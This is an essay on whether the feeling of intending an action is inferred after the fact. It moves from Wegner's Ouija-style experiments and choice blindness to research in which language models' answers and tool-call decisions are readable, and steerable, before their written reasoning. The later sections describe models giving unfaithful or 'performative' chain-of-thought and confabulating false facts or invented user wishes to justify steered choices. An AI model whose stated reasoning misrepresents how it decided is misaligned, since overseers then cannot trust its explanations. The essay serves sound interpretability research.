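If the feeling of willing is an inference, an experimenter should be able to make people feel that they willed something another person did. Wegner and Wheatley tried this with 51 undergraduates and a device modelled on a Ouija board.

Each student sat across a small table from a confederate of the experimenters who posed as another participant. Both put their fingertips on a 12-centimetre square board mounted on a computer mouse, and together they moved a cursor in slow circles over a picture of about 50 toys from the children's book *I Spy*. Every 30 seconds or so they had to stop. Each then privately marked a line to show how much they had intended the stop, from "I allowed the stop to happen" (0%) to "I intended to make the stop" (100%).

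The student wore headphones. On each trial, a voice said a word, such as "swan", and a ten-second burst of music signalled that it was time to stop. The experimenter said that the words were a mild distraction and that the other person was hearing different ones, but the confederate heard no such words or music. On most trials the confederate let the student decide where to stop. On four trials, the confederate heard an instruction to steer to a particular toy and a countdown to the moment of stopping. The student heard the name of that toy 30 seconds before the forced stop, 5 seconds before it, 1 second before it, or 1 second after it.

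The students rated the forced stops as 52% intended on average. Ratings were higher when the word came 1 or 5 seconds before the stop and lower when it came 30 seconds before or 1 second after, as the priority condition predicts. The pattern was only narrowly statistically significant (p ≈ 0.03). The confederate could not always force the stop in time, so Wegner and Wheatley discarded those trials. That left between 27 and 40 usable ratings at each timing, and only eight students had usable ratings at all four.

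Hearing a toy named might have led the students to steer toward it, in which case they would have been partly right to claim responsibility for the stop. To check, Wegner and Wheatley looked at the trials on which the students could stop where they liked. On average, the cursor stopped 7.60 cm from a toy when the word had named it and 7.83 cm away when the word had named something not in the picture. That difference could be due to chance, so hearing the word did not seem to draw the students' hands toward the toy.

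The ratings are harder to interpret than the timing. Even on the free stops, students rated their intention at only 56%. Two people had their hands on the board throughout, so even a real choice felt shared. The forced stops therefore came close to a fairly weak feeling of willing, not to the feeling of pressing a key alone. The students also said afterwards that they had often searched the picture for the toy they heard named. A student who has just found the swan may well want the cursor to stop there. If it does, "I intended to make the stop" is partly true, because the student had something like that intention and was wrong only about whose hand carried it out. Students rated whether they had intended the stop, not whether they had caused it, so the ratings cannot separate the two.

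Henk Aarts, Ruud Custers and Wegner later found a similar effect without a confederate. Participants tried to stop a square moving on a screen, but the computer could also have stopped it. They judged themselves more responsible for the stop when the experimenters had primed them with the position where the square came to rest. Aarts et al. (2005) argue that such judgments are always inferences, because nobody can observe the link between an action and its effect. But both experiments deliberately left it unclear who had acted, and people may rely on cues such as a recent thought only when they have little other evidence.

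### Acting without the feeling

The theory also predicts the reverse error, in which people do something but feel that they did not. Most cases come from outside the laboratory.

Dowsers who search for water with a forked stick often say that it moves by itself. A slight turn of the wrists can make the stick's point whip up or down, but the result is hard to predict from the turn, so the dowser never has a thought that matches the movement. In the nineteenth century, people sat with their hands on a table and waited for spirits to move it, and sometimes the table moved. The physicist Michael Faraday put force gauges between the hands and the table and found that the hands were pushing it.

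After brain damage, the left hand of a patient with alien hand syndrome groped for nearby objects, picked at her clothes and even grasped her throat while she slept, so she slept with the arm tied. She never denied that the hand was hers, but she spoke of it as if it acted on its own. People under hypnosis, by contrast, know what is coming. The hypnotist says that an arm is rising, the person thinks of it rising, and it rises, often without any feeling of lifting it. Wegner and Wheatley suggest that the person comes to see the hypnotist as the cause and their own thoughts as an echo, so the exclusivity condition fails.

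Wegner and Valerie Fuller deliberately produced a failure of exclusivity. Students rested their fingers on "yes" and "no" keys with a confederate's fingers on top of theirs. They heard easy questions, such as whether Washington, DC is the capital of the United States, and had to sense the confederate's tiny movements and press the key that person wanted. The confederate heard no questions and made no relevant movements. The students still pressed the correct key 87% of the time, and attributed 37% of the influence on the answers to the confederate. Something similar probably happens in facilitated communication, in which a helper steadies a disabled person's hand at a keyboard. Tests have traced the messages to the helpers, who believe they are only helping.

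These cases make it hard to maintain that the feeling simply accompanies voluntary action, but they do not show that the three conditions fully explain the feeling. Wegner and Wheatley accept that signals from the brain's motor commands and from the muscles also contribute to the sense of acting. They reply that people also feel will in purely mental acts, such as concentrating, which do not involve the muscles.

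Experiments with Libet's clock also support the idea that the feeling of willing is an inference, because events after a movement change when people say they intended it. *Free Will and Neuroscience* describes several. When Lau and colleagues applied a magnetic pulse over the pre-SMA 200 ms after a movement, people reported an earlier intention. Banks and Isham played a tone 5 to 60 ms after a button press to make the press seem later than it was, and the longer the delay, the later people said they had intended to press. Kühn and Brass told people to respond quickly to a letter, and on some trials a signal then invited them to choose whether to go ahead or stop. People sometimes said they had decided to go ahead when their reaction times showed that they had failed to stop in time.

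People can know what they intend to do before they do it, so it would be going too far to conclude that they make up their intentions afterwards. In *Action fluency and conscious intention*, Huang, Seghezzi and Haggard had 51 people type as many words as they could from a category such as animals. At random moments between words a tone sounded, and participants said whether they had been about to type a word and, if so, which one. By this measure, people knew what they were about to type more than a second before they typed it. Since they could state these intentions before acting, they weren't reconstructing them from the act, though this doesn't show whether the intentions caused it.

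### Reasons for choices that people did not make

People can be wrong in a similar way about their reasons for acting. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed evidence that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments. They argued that people often explain a choice by drawing on a general theory of why anyone would make it, and that the explanation can be a confabulation, meaning it sounds sincere but is false.

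In their best-known example, shoppers compared articles of clothing at a stall. According to *The limits of introspection*, shoppers chose the item on the far right four times as often as the one on the far left, whichever item was there. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare add that shoppers explained their choices by talking about the clothes. Nobody gave position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied that it had influenced them when asked.

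*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics conclude too much from this example because they misidentify what the shoppers were introspecting on. The sceptical reading does seem to have a gap, since a shopper who says "I liked the knit" may be accurately reporting what she noticed and liked, even though she doesn't know why she liked it more on the right-hand side. The data also concern groups, so although some shoppers must have preferred the item on the right for its own sake, nobody can say which.

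Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, avoided the second problem with a card trick. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked the person to explain the choice. Each person saw 15 pairs, and on three of them the experimenter used a hidden duplicate to hand over the face the person had *not* chosen.

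People noticed 46 of the 354 switches (13%) at the time. Even when they had unlimited time to choose and the two faces looked quite different, they caught no more than 27% at the time. Including switches that people only later claimed in an interview to have noticed brought the total across all conditions to at most 26%. People who caught one switch grew suspicious, and excluding their later trials lowers the rate further. Johansson told the BPS Research Digest that the interviews also ruled out that people had noticed but been afraid to say so.

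Participants then explained the choice they had not made. Independent raters, who did not know which explanations followed a switch, scored them for emotion, detail and confidence, and found no difference between these and explanations of real choices. Some explanations were plainly false, such as a participant claiming to have chosen a woman for her dark hair when the original choice was blonde. Others accidentally described the original choice. One participant, holding a photograph of a solemn face, said she had picked it because it was smiling.

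The effect extends beyond faces. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) switched jams and teas on shoppers who had just picked a favourite, and the shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches. They missed at least half of the switches even between jams as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

Choice blindness is strong evidence that a fluent explanation need not come from the process that made the choice. Johansson and colleagues raise the radical possibility that ordinary explanations are mostly confabulated too, since nothing in the wording gives the false ones away. But the experiment does not test that. The switch came after the choice, so it left the original reasons, conscious or not, untouched. People may simply have looked at the photograph in their hand and said what was attractive about it, which would be honest about the face and wrong about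 the past. (Researchers have since looked for a similar effect in language models, by steering them toward an answer and reading the reasoning they write.)

### Whether intentions do any work

Wegner's evidence supports the claim that the feeling of willing can be mistaken. Only the further claim that conscious intentions never cause actions would establish the third premise of the argument from Libet, that deliberation does not produce the choice. Mele, Nahmias and the philosopher Tim Bayne have objected that showing the feeling can be mistaken does not show that intentions have no effect. In I Spy, the confederate's hand stopped the cursor, so the student's thought did not. When someone uses a mouse alone, there is no other hand on it, and the experiment gives no reason to think that the person's intention has no effect.

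Wegner's wording encouraged people to treat the claims as one. Wegner and Wheatley call it an error to believe that conscious thoughts cause actions, and Wegner later compared intentions to a car's turn signals, which indicate a turn without causing it. But the claim that unconscious mechanisms produce both the thought and the act was part of their initial model, not a finding from the experiment. Zhu (2004), in *Is conscious will an illusion?*, finds "unwarranted leaps" in the argument. Ainslie (2004), in *The self is virtual, the will is not illusory*, accepts that the sense of owning an action may be illusory but denies that the will is.

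In his 2004 reply to critics, Wegner conceded that thought could still cause action even if the feeling of willing was unreliable, writing, "Of course it can." He distinguished the empirical will, the actual causal relation between a person's thoughts and actions, from the phenomenal will, the experience of willing. His theory was only about the experience. He left it to experiments to settle whether a conscious thought causes a given action, and added that nobody had yet fully demonstrated that the thought had to be conscious. This position is reasonable but hard to reconcile with his turn-signal analogy.

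Wegner still held that the feeling of willing is never correct, which he inferred from the fact that it can be mistaken. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger called this inference a non sequitur. Wegner defended it by arguing that if the feeling really sensed from inside what caused an action, it would never be wrong. To allow for errors, he said, the mind would need one system for actions with a genuine feeling of will, another for actions with a false one, and a third to choose between them. He thought it simpler to suppose that one system produces actions while another watches and estimates who was responsible.

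That is a good argument against direct sensing, but the estimates can still be true, and Wegner himself said that the second system gets it right much of the time. A fuel gauge also works by inference, and it is usually accurate even though it occasionally sticks. So "never correct" can only mean "never a direct reading", which many of his critics could accept.

Experiments on planning give more direct evidence about intentions. Peter Gollwitzer and others have asked some people to decide exactly when and where they will do something they already intend to do, and left others with only the general aim. Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran pooled 94 such tests in 2006 and found that specific plans improved people's success in reaching their goals by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Because the experimenters chose who made a plan, the difference can't be due to more determined people planning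 more. Mele argues from results like these that conscious intentions affect what people do.

Wegner could reply that the instruction to plan also changes the brain in ways the person is unaware of, and that those changes are what affect behavior. The experiments cannot exclude this, since nobody can give people a conscious plan without whatever brain activity underlies it. But he would then no longer be claiming that intentions have no effect on action, only that their being conscious may add nothing. I Spy offers no evidence for this narrower claim.

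Wegner and Wheatley cited Gollwitzer's work as a sign that a plan made long in advance does not produce the feeling of will. Gollwitzer had proposed that once someone has resolved to go when the light turns green, the green light may trigger the action automatically, with no further thought and no feeling of will. If he is right, an intention can cause an action without the feeling, so the absence of the feeling is no better a guide to what caused an action than its presence.

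Wegner thought the feeling of willing comes too late, or from the wrong source, to cause the act it is about. He did not consider it epiphenomenal, meaning that it has no effects, because people remember it and respond to it. Someone who feels that they meant a remark that hurt a friend may apologise and be more careful next time.

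## Answers and tool calls readable before a model writes its reasoning

Johansson and colleagues could only swap the photographs after people had chosen, but researchers can intervene earlier with a language model. They can read its activations before it starts reasoning, push them toward a different answer, and see what reasoning it then writes. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) did this for yes-or-no answers in the study with the question about Mbappé, which they also published as *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*. Esakkiraja and colleagues did much the same for a model's choice of whether to use a tool.

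### Earlier doubts about written reasoning

Researchers already had evidence that a chain of thought can misrepresent how a model reached its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models prompts containing cues that favoured a particular answer. Models could switch to that answer and write plausible reasoning for it without mentioning the cue. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues altered the reasoning itself, for example by inserting a mistake. According to Cox and colleagues, Lanham's team found that models ignored their reasoning on many tasks when they gave an answer. Lanham's team called reasoning "post-hoc" if the answer was settled before the model began writing the reasoning.

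These experiments changed a model's input and looked at its output. In 2025 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, examined the internal computation between the two. It found that when Claude wrote rhyming verse, it picked the rhyme word before writing the line leading up to it. *Committed Before Reasoning* points out that this analysis traced one pass through the model at a time, in a model that outsiders cannot inspect. Planning a rhyme also differs from settling an answer early, since the words leading up to the rhyme give no reasons for it. But the result showed that a model can represent a word well before writing it.

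### Probing for yes and no

Cox and colleagues tested three models from the Qwen 2.5 family and two from the Gemma 2 family, all small by current standards. Their makers had trained them to follow instructions, but not to reason at length before answering. Each prompt contained four worked examples, whose reasoning followed a set pattern, and then a question from one of four tasks:

- Anachronisms asks whether a sentence puts something in the wrong period, such as an iPhone at the bombardment of Iwo Jima.
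- Social Chemistry asks whether an action is appropriate, such as "keeping things clean".
- Sports Understanding asks whether a sentence about sport is plausible.
- Logical Deduction describes, say, the order of three books on a shelf and asks whether a statement about them fits.

The probe subtracts the average activations of the "no" runs from those of the "yes" runs. Suppose a model had only two activations at the final colon of the prompt. Two "yes" runs have the values (2, 1) and (4, 1), and two "no" runs have (1, 2) and (1, 4). The averages are (3, 1) and (1, 3), so the direction from "no" to "yes" is

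$$\mathbf{w} = (3, 1) - (1, 3) = (2, -2).$$

A new run at (3, 2) would then score

$$\frac{3 \times 2 + 2 \times (-2)}{\sqrt{3^2 + 2^2}\,\sqrt{2^2 + (-2)^2}} = \frac{2}{\sqrt{13}\,\sqrt{8}} \approx 0.20.$$

The two "yes" runs score 0.32 and 0.51, and the two "no" runs score −0.32 and −0.51, so the new run looks like a weak "yes". The real models have over a thousand activations per layer, but the arithmetic is the same. Cox and colleagues built a probe at every layer and reported the best one's AUC on the test questions, which slightly overstates the probes' performance.

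The accuracies in the table are averages over the five models, and the AUCs are the range across them.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Probe AUC before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 78% | 80% | 0.99–1.00 |
| Social Chemistry | 86% | 86% | 0.99–1.00 |
| Sports Understanding | 72% | 82% | 0.81–0.96 |
| Logical Deduction | 69% | 78% | 0.69–0.88 |

The probes were almost perfect on the two tasks where reasoning hardly improved accuracy and weakest on Logical Deduction, where reasoning helped most. Cox and colleagues take this to mean that on Logical Deduction the models work out the answer while they write their reasoning.

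That is probably part of the explanation, but the details don't fit it very well. Reasoning helped almost as much on Sports Understanding as on Logical Deduction (9.4 points against 9.7), yet the average AUC was 0.91 on the first and 0.75 on the second. Within Logical Deduction, the larger Gemma model gained 24 points from reasoning and had the highest AUC, 0.88, while the smaller one gained nothing and had the lowest, 0.69. If a low AUC meant that the model was still working out the answer, the larger model should have had the lower AUC. The smaller model may just answer these questions erratically, which would leave little for the probe to predict.

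If a model answers nearly every Anachronisms question correctly, a probe can get a near-perfect AUC just by detecting the correct answer. But the smallest Qwen model got only 67% of the questions right after reasoning, and its probe still had an AUC of 0.988. With equal numbers of "yes" and "no" questions, a probe that detected the correct answer perfectly but carried no other information about the model would have an AUC between 0.67 and 0.80 for this model's answers, depending on how the mistakes were split between the two kinds of question. The actual probe must therefore have picked up something about the answers this particular model gives, including its mistakes.

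### Removing the reasoning or making it wrong

In an earlier write-up, Cox and colleagues give the example of a student who knows the answer to an exam problem on sight but still writes out the steps. The student might derive the answer properly and give whatever result the derivation produces, or might write the steps as a formality and give the answer they already had in mind. A probe can't distinguish the corresponding cases in a model, because the early answer is readable in both.

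Cox and colleagues tested whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by tampering with that reasoning. For each model and task, they took 50 runs in which the model had answered correctly. In one test, they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis and made the model answer immediately. In the other, they had GPT-5 edit the reasoning as little as possible so that it implied the opposite answer. The table gives the share of answers that changed, averaged over the five models, with the range in brackets.

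| Task | Reasoning removed | Reasoning made wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 7% (2–14%) | 68% (52–78%) |
| Social Chemistry | 1% (0–2%) | 18% (10–38%) |
| Sports Understanding | 24% (10–52%) | 36% (16–54%) |
| Logical Deduction | 6% (0–20%) | 32% (18–40%) |

Cox and colleagues conclude that the answers depend little on the reasoning. That seems right for Social Chemistry but not for Anachronisms, where the probes predicted the original answers almost perfectly, yet wrong reasoning overturned more than half of them in every model.

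So an answer can be readable before the reasoning and still depend on it. In an ordinary run on Anachronisms, the reasoning usually agrees with the early answer, which is why removing the reasoning makes so little difference. Different reasoning could have changed the answer. This is a problem for the argument's step from its first premise, that there is an early signal, to its third, that deliberation has no effect. Social Chemistry and Anachronisms have the same AUCs, but wrong reasoning changed nearly four times as many answers on Anachronisms.

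The models may follow wrong reasoning so readily because they have learned to continue whatever text is in front of them, and because the four worked examples taught them to give the answer the reasoning implies. They treat their own reasoning the same way, since it also reaches them as text.

The results with the reasoning removed also make a low AUC poor evidence that a model is still undecided. On Logical Deduction, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the same answer in all 50 runs without its reasoning, yet the probe's AUC was only 0.69. The model evidently did not need the reasoning to reach those answers, even though the probe could not read them well at the colon. It may have computed them only when it had to write them down. The 50 runs include only correct answers, so they may also come from the easier questions.

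Models trained to reason at length also tend to make the same decision when researchers switch the reasoning off. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) examines whether such models comply with a request or refuse it. The models made the same decision with and without reasoning on 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of request. Reasoning did not consistently improve any model at both refusing what it should refuse and complying with the rest. It mostly made models either more willing or less willing to comply with both kinds of request. Like the ellipsis test, this shows that reasoning is often unnecessary for the decision, but not that it has no influence when present.

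### Steering toward the wrong answer

Cox and colleagues then tested whether the probe's direction has any effect on the answer, by adding it to the activations while the model wrote. In the example with two activations, take the "no" run at (1, 4), which scores −0.51. Steering it once gives

$$(1, 4) + (2, -2) = (3, 2),$$

which scores 0.20 and now looks like a "yes". Adding (2, 2) instead, a push of the same length at right angles to the first, gives (3, 6). That still scores −0.32, a "no". A push in an unrelated direction should therefore leave the answer alone unless it damages the model in some other way.

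They steered runs that the model had got right, always toward the wrong answer, and increased the strength until the model stopped giving answers in a readable form. For comparison, they pushed in a new random direction for each question. The probe's direction changed more answers than the random ones for every model and task, and the difference was clearest in the larger models, which random pushes disturbed less. (The random pushes also covered questions that the model had originally got wrong, so the comparison is not quite like for like.)

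Cox and colleagues report in their abstract for the ICML machine-learning conference that steering changed over 50% of answers. But the share changed by random pushes levelled off at around half, as one would expect if the pushes disrupted the model and left it guessing. The evidence that the direction matters is therefore the difference between the effects of steering and random pushes.

A more serious problem is that Cox and colleagues added the direction at every token after the prompt, including the tokens in which the model writes its answer. Some of the effect may therefore come from making "yes" or "no" more likely at the last moment, independently of anything earlier. They acknowledge this and suggest that future work stop adding the direction before the answer begins. Their experiment shows that a direction found before the reasoning can influence the answer when someone adds it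 later. But they never changed the activations at the colon, which the probe reads, so it is still unknown whether those activations influence the answer in an ordinary run.

It is also unclear whether the direction represents an answer. When Cox and colleagues looked up which words it most resembles, they found "impossible" for Anachronisms and "unlikely" for Sports Understanding, among many meaningless fragments. They conclude that the probes detect general concepts such as plausibility, which determine the answer once the question is known. If so, the early signal is the model's assessment of the sentence. For a question about plausibility, that assessment nearly settles the answer, but the results with wrong reasoning suggest that something can still intervene between the two.

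Steering failed in the one reasoning model Cox and colleagues tried, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. The probes were considerably weaker than in the other models on every task except Anachronisms, where the AUC was still above 0.9. Even on Anachronisms, steering along the probe's direction changed hardly more answers than steering in random directions. Cox and colleagues speculate that training a model to reason makes its answer depend more on the text it writes. One model isn't enough to establish that, and their steering method may suit this model badly. The Anachronisms result does show again that an answer a probe can read accurately can be hard to change by steering along the probe's direction.

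### False premises in the steered reasoning

If steering changes a model's answer, the model's reasoning has to either support the new answer or contradict it. For the wrong answers that steering produced, Cox and colleagues used another model, GPT-5-mini, to check whether the reasoning contained a false premise and whether the answer followed from the reasoning. They call it "confabulation" when the reasoning contains a false premise and the wrong answer follows from it.

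One steered model was asked whether Ada finished first in a golf tournament where Mel had finished above her. It wrote that since Mel finished above Ada, Ada must have finished above Mel, and concluded that Ada came first. Another model reached a wrong answer without any false premise, correctly stating that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand and then calling the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible.

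GPT-5-mini labeled 47 of 200 sampled steered answers as confabulation. In another 40, the premises were true but the answer didn't follow from them. The largest group, 108, had both false premises and an answer that didn't follow, which suggests that steering had often just damaged the model's reasoning. When GPT-5-mini classified the same answers again, it gave about 82% of them the same label. Some labels are debatable, since one answer labeled as confabulation called "telling on people" appropriate because it amounts to whistleblowing, which is at least partly a matter of opinion.

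Cox and colleagues found clearer cases in their earlier test of the larger Gemma model on sports questions. Of 69 steered answers, 31 were confabulations, and in another 34 the premises were true but the answer didn't follow from them. In one example, the model was asked whether a sentence about De'Aaron Fox, a basketball player, scoring a bicycle kick was plausible. It wrote that bicycle kicks are common in basketball and concluded that the sentence was plausible.

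This looks like a model inventing facts to support an answer it has already chosen. Cox and colleagues thought it unlikely that steering had instead corrupted what the model represents about the world, leaving it to reason faithfully from false facts. A general push toward doubt could make a model call every sentence implausible. But making an implausible sentence seem plausible takes a specific falsehood that links the player to the action, and the model produced suitable ones for many different sports.

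That is a reasonable argument, but their later finding about what the direction represents weakens it. If the direction represents something like plausibility, steering along it may make any player and any action seem to belong together. A model in that state would write something like "Bicycle kicks are common in basketball" without needing to have settled on an answer first. This explanation does not cover the model that called limes the cheapest and then denied it. But the same thing would be expected if steering acted directly on the answer tokens, so that case is weak evidence that the answer was settled in advance.

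The people who explained a choice they had not made gave a false account of their own reasons. The steered models made false statements about basketball and golf before they answered, so those statements may have helped cause the answer.

### Choosing whether to call a tool

Esakkiraja and colleagues studied models trained to reason at length, mainly Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They used two sets of requests. In the first, When2Call, the right response may be to call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing information, or admit that the tools can't help. They built the second from BFCL, a benchmark for tool use, by combining simple requests that a tool can meet with requests that none of the available tools fit. For both sets, the probe only had to predict whether the model would call a tool.

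Just before the first word of reasoning, the AUC was above 0.9 for both models on both collections, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases. It dropped early in the reasoning, about 5% of the way through, and climbed to nearly 1 by the end. The prediction from before the reasoning agreed with the final one on more than 80% of requests, and the final one almost always matched what the model did. The early prediction was therefore wrong on up to a fifth of requests, either because the probe misclassified the activations or because the reasoning changed the outcome.

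The drop is hard to interpret. Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that reasoning introduces uncertainty as the model checks its first inclination. But the drop could also occur if the model's leaning stayed the same. Just before reasoning begins, every run is at the same point in the prompt. By 5% of the way in, each run has reached a different word in a different sentence, and the activations also reflect those differences, which could make the leaning harder for a simple probe to find. Following individual runs through their reasoning is a better way to tell whether the answer changes.

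They also probed GPT-OSS 20B, the reasoning model that had given Cox and colleagues weak results on logic and sports questions. Its tool calls were strongly predictable before it reasoned. Because the model was the same, OpenAI's training alone can't explain the difference. A model may simply be able to judge on a first reading whether a tool fits a request, just as it can spot an anachronism like an iPhone at Iwo Jima.

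For steering, Esakkiraja and colleagues used the average difference between runs with and without a tool call, again from just before the reasoning. They pushed some runs away from a call the model would have made and others toward one it would not have made, with 100 requests for each. At the strongest setting, these shares of runs changed:

| Model and requests | Reasoning | Tool call prevented | Tool call induced |
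|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | on | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | off | 18% | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | on | 26% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | off | 20% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | on | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | on | 58% | 79% |

As a control, they steered with a direction of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task, and no decisions changed. This is a cleaner result than Cox and colleagues got from random pushes, though it rests on a single unrelated direction. The range from 11% to 79% is harder to explain. Steering seems to change GLM-Z1-9B's decisions much less often on one collection than on the other, but the researchers made the push two and a half times larger on BFCL to match the model's larger activations there, so the two rows may not be comparable.

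One request to Qwen3-4B was to play "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model wrote that it could not play the song. With steering, it wrote that the tool only changes the volume, reasoned that the user might want that anyway, and set the volume to 100.

Two other models, GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared the reasoning with and without steering and sorted the differences into six categories. They agreed on the category for 161 of the tool calls that steering had induced. In 108 of these, the reasoning justified the call with invented facts, values or wishes of the user, and in 48 more it mentioned a good reason not to call the tool and then dismissed it. Esakkiraja and colleagues conclude that models tend to rationalise decisions imposed by steering.

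Invented support was much less common when steering prevented a call, appearing in only 4 of the 88 cases on which the two judges agreed. Mostly the model hedged more than before or went back and forth. In one case, it had been about to search for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, but under steering it questioned whether it needed to know the state, then abandoned the search and asked for more details. The task probably explains much of this contrast. A model can avoid a call just by finding something to doubt, but making one requires specific values, such as a volume of 100, and the category of invented support included made-up default values. A model that calls a tool without enough information will therefore nearly always seem to be confabulating.

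### Easier to steer with reasoning on

Qwen3-4B can answer with its reasoning switched on or off. Steering worked better with reasoning on in all four comparisons, and on When2Call it changed more than twice as many decisions. We would expect little difference if the decision were complete before the reasoning and the reasoning only justified it. Esakkiraja and colleagues report the difference without explaining it.

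The simplest explanation is that a model that reasons gets steered more times. The researchers added the direction while the model read the prompt and again at every token it wrote. On When2Call, the steered runs in which the decision changed averaged more than 700 tokens of reasoning. Each addition can make the next word favor or oppose using the tool, and the model then reads that word as part of its own reasoning. With reasoning off, the model goes almost straight to the decision, so there is little text over which the effect can accumulate.

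The lengths of the unsteered runs are consistent with this. For both models, on both collections and in both directions, the model's unsteered reasoning was longer on average in the cases where steering changed the decision. The difference was often large, such as 420 tokens against 158 for calls induced in Qwen3-4B on When2Call, though it was negligible in one of the eight comparisons. The published averages can't show whether this is because more tokens mean more pushes, or because a model may write more when a request is a close call, which should be easier to tip whatever the number of pushes.

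A more mundane possibility is that the direction fits one mode better than the other. The researchers seem to have computed it from runs with reasoning on, and the prompt ends differently when reasoning is off, so adding the same direction may not have the intended effect there. Adding it only while the model reads the prompt would help settle the matter. If decisions still changed at the same rate, the early activations would be causing the change. If the effect mostly disappeared, it must have passed through the reasoning.

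If the pushes do build up through the text, the steering results support a different conclusion from the one in the paper's title, *Therefore I am. I Think*. The model would reach its decision partly through its reasoning, and steering would work largely by changing that reasoning. This would also fit the Anachronisms result, where changing the reasoning was enough to change the answer.

Steering can control a model's choice without matching the way the model represents that choice, so even successful steering is limited evidence about how a model normally decides. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* steered five open models both toward and away from using tools. If the steering direction were a single "tool" signal, the activations at the steps where models used a tool would line up neatly with it, but they did not.

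### Predicting the choice from the prompt

Whatever a probe reads just before the reasoning comes from the prompt, so a baseline that only counts the prompt's words might predict these tool calls about as well. Some When2Call prompts come with no tools, so the model has nothing to call. In the BFCL requests, the tools either suit the task or are unrelated to it, so counting the words a request shares with the tool descriptions could predict many of the model's decisions. The two kinds of request also come from different parts of BFCL and may differ in style. Neither Esakkiraja and colleagues nor Cox and colleagues include such a baseline in their main results, though Cox and colleagues' Anachronisms questions mention things like iPhones, which a word count could pick up.

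The probe for the smallest Qwen model predicted that model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. A classifier that detected only anachronisms could not do this. But a classifier trained on the model's own answers might, if certain words reliably mislead the model, so these studies need one as a baseline.

In *Why2Speak*, the early probe did not clearly beat a text-only baseline. Later probes stayed at the baseline's level until at least three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, then reached an AUC of 0.976 at the end. The early AUCs for tool calls are much higher than the early AUCs in *Why2Speak*, but without a baseline, we can't tell how much of them comes from the wording.

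*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* raises a separate objection, that a probe may be detecting the word a model is about to write instead of its final answer. A text baseline would not address this objection.

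## When a model's answer settles during its reasoning

To find when a model's answer settles, researchers have to follow each run through its reasoning and look for the point after which the answer stays the same. A probe that reads the model only just before it reasons gives one early prediction, so it can't show whether the answer changes later.

### Reading an answer and forcing one

Researchers can test when a model's answer settles in two ways. They can train probes on activations from different points in the chain of thought and see how early the probes predict the final answer. Or they can cut the reasoning off partway, insert the marker that ends it, and make the model answer immediately.

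A probe shows whether the activations contain information about the eventual answer without disturbing the run, though the model may not be using that information yet. Forcing the model to answer partway through shows what it would answer if it had to stop there, which bears more directly on whether it needed the rest of the reasoning. But the demand for an answer triggers further computation, which may produce an answer the model had not reached before the demand.

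Cutting a model's reasoning short can also change how it behaves. In *Why2Speak*, Qwen3-8B decides whether to speak up in a group conversation. It interrupts at 99% of the moments when it should stay silent if reasoning is switched off, and at 23% if it reasons. Cutting its reasoning in half changed 28% of its decisions, while replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed 40%. Nearly all the changes were toward speaking. Much of the effect therefore came from pushing the model back into its habit of interrupting, so the 28% is weak evidence that it needed the second half of its reasoning. The gap of about 13 percentage points between the two interventions is better evidence that the content of the first half mattered.

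### Easy and hard questions

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used both methods on two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. The models answered four-option multiple-choice questions. Some came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of exam questions that cover 57 subjects and mostly require recall. Others came from GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. A third model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the reasoning text and judged at each step which answer, if any, the reasoning was heading toward.

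A probe on a single token's activations did badly here. Averaged over all points in DeepSeek-R1's MMLU reasoning, it was right 32% of the time. The researchers got 88% with an attention probe, which combines the activations of all the tokens so far into a weighted average,

$$\mathbf{z} = \sum_i a_i\,\mathbf{x}_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{e^{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{x}_i}}{\sum_j e^{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{x}_j}},$$

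and predicts the answer from $\mathbf{z}$. Training sets the direction $\mathbf{q}$, which determines how much each token counts. If $\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{x}$ is 2 for one token and 0 for another, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. The probe can therefore find an answer that shows up clearly at only a few tokens.

On MMLU, the probes and the forced answers were both accurate from the start of the reasoning, well before the monitor could predict the final answer from the text. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses, the probe's confidence in the final answer was at least 90% throughout. On a question about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe was confident from the start, but the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative.

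On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started much lower and improved gradually. At the start of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, neither the probe nor the forced answer matched the final answer on about 40% of questions. Two independent random guesses would both miss on 56%, so some information about the final answer was available early even on this benchmark.

The researchers compared how steeply the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy rose during the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference in slope was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, so the two rose at about the same rate on the hard questions. For GPT-OSS, the differences were 0.435 and 0.227. The effect of difficulty is therefore much clearer in DeepSeek-R1 than in GPT-OSS.

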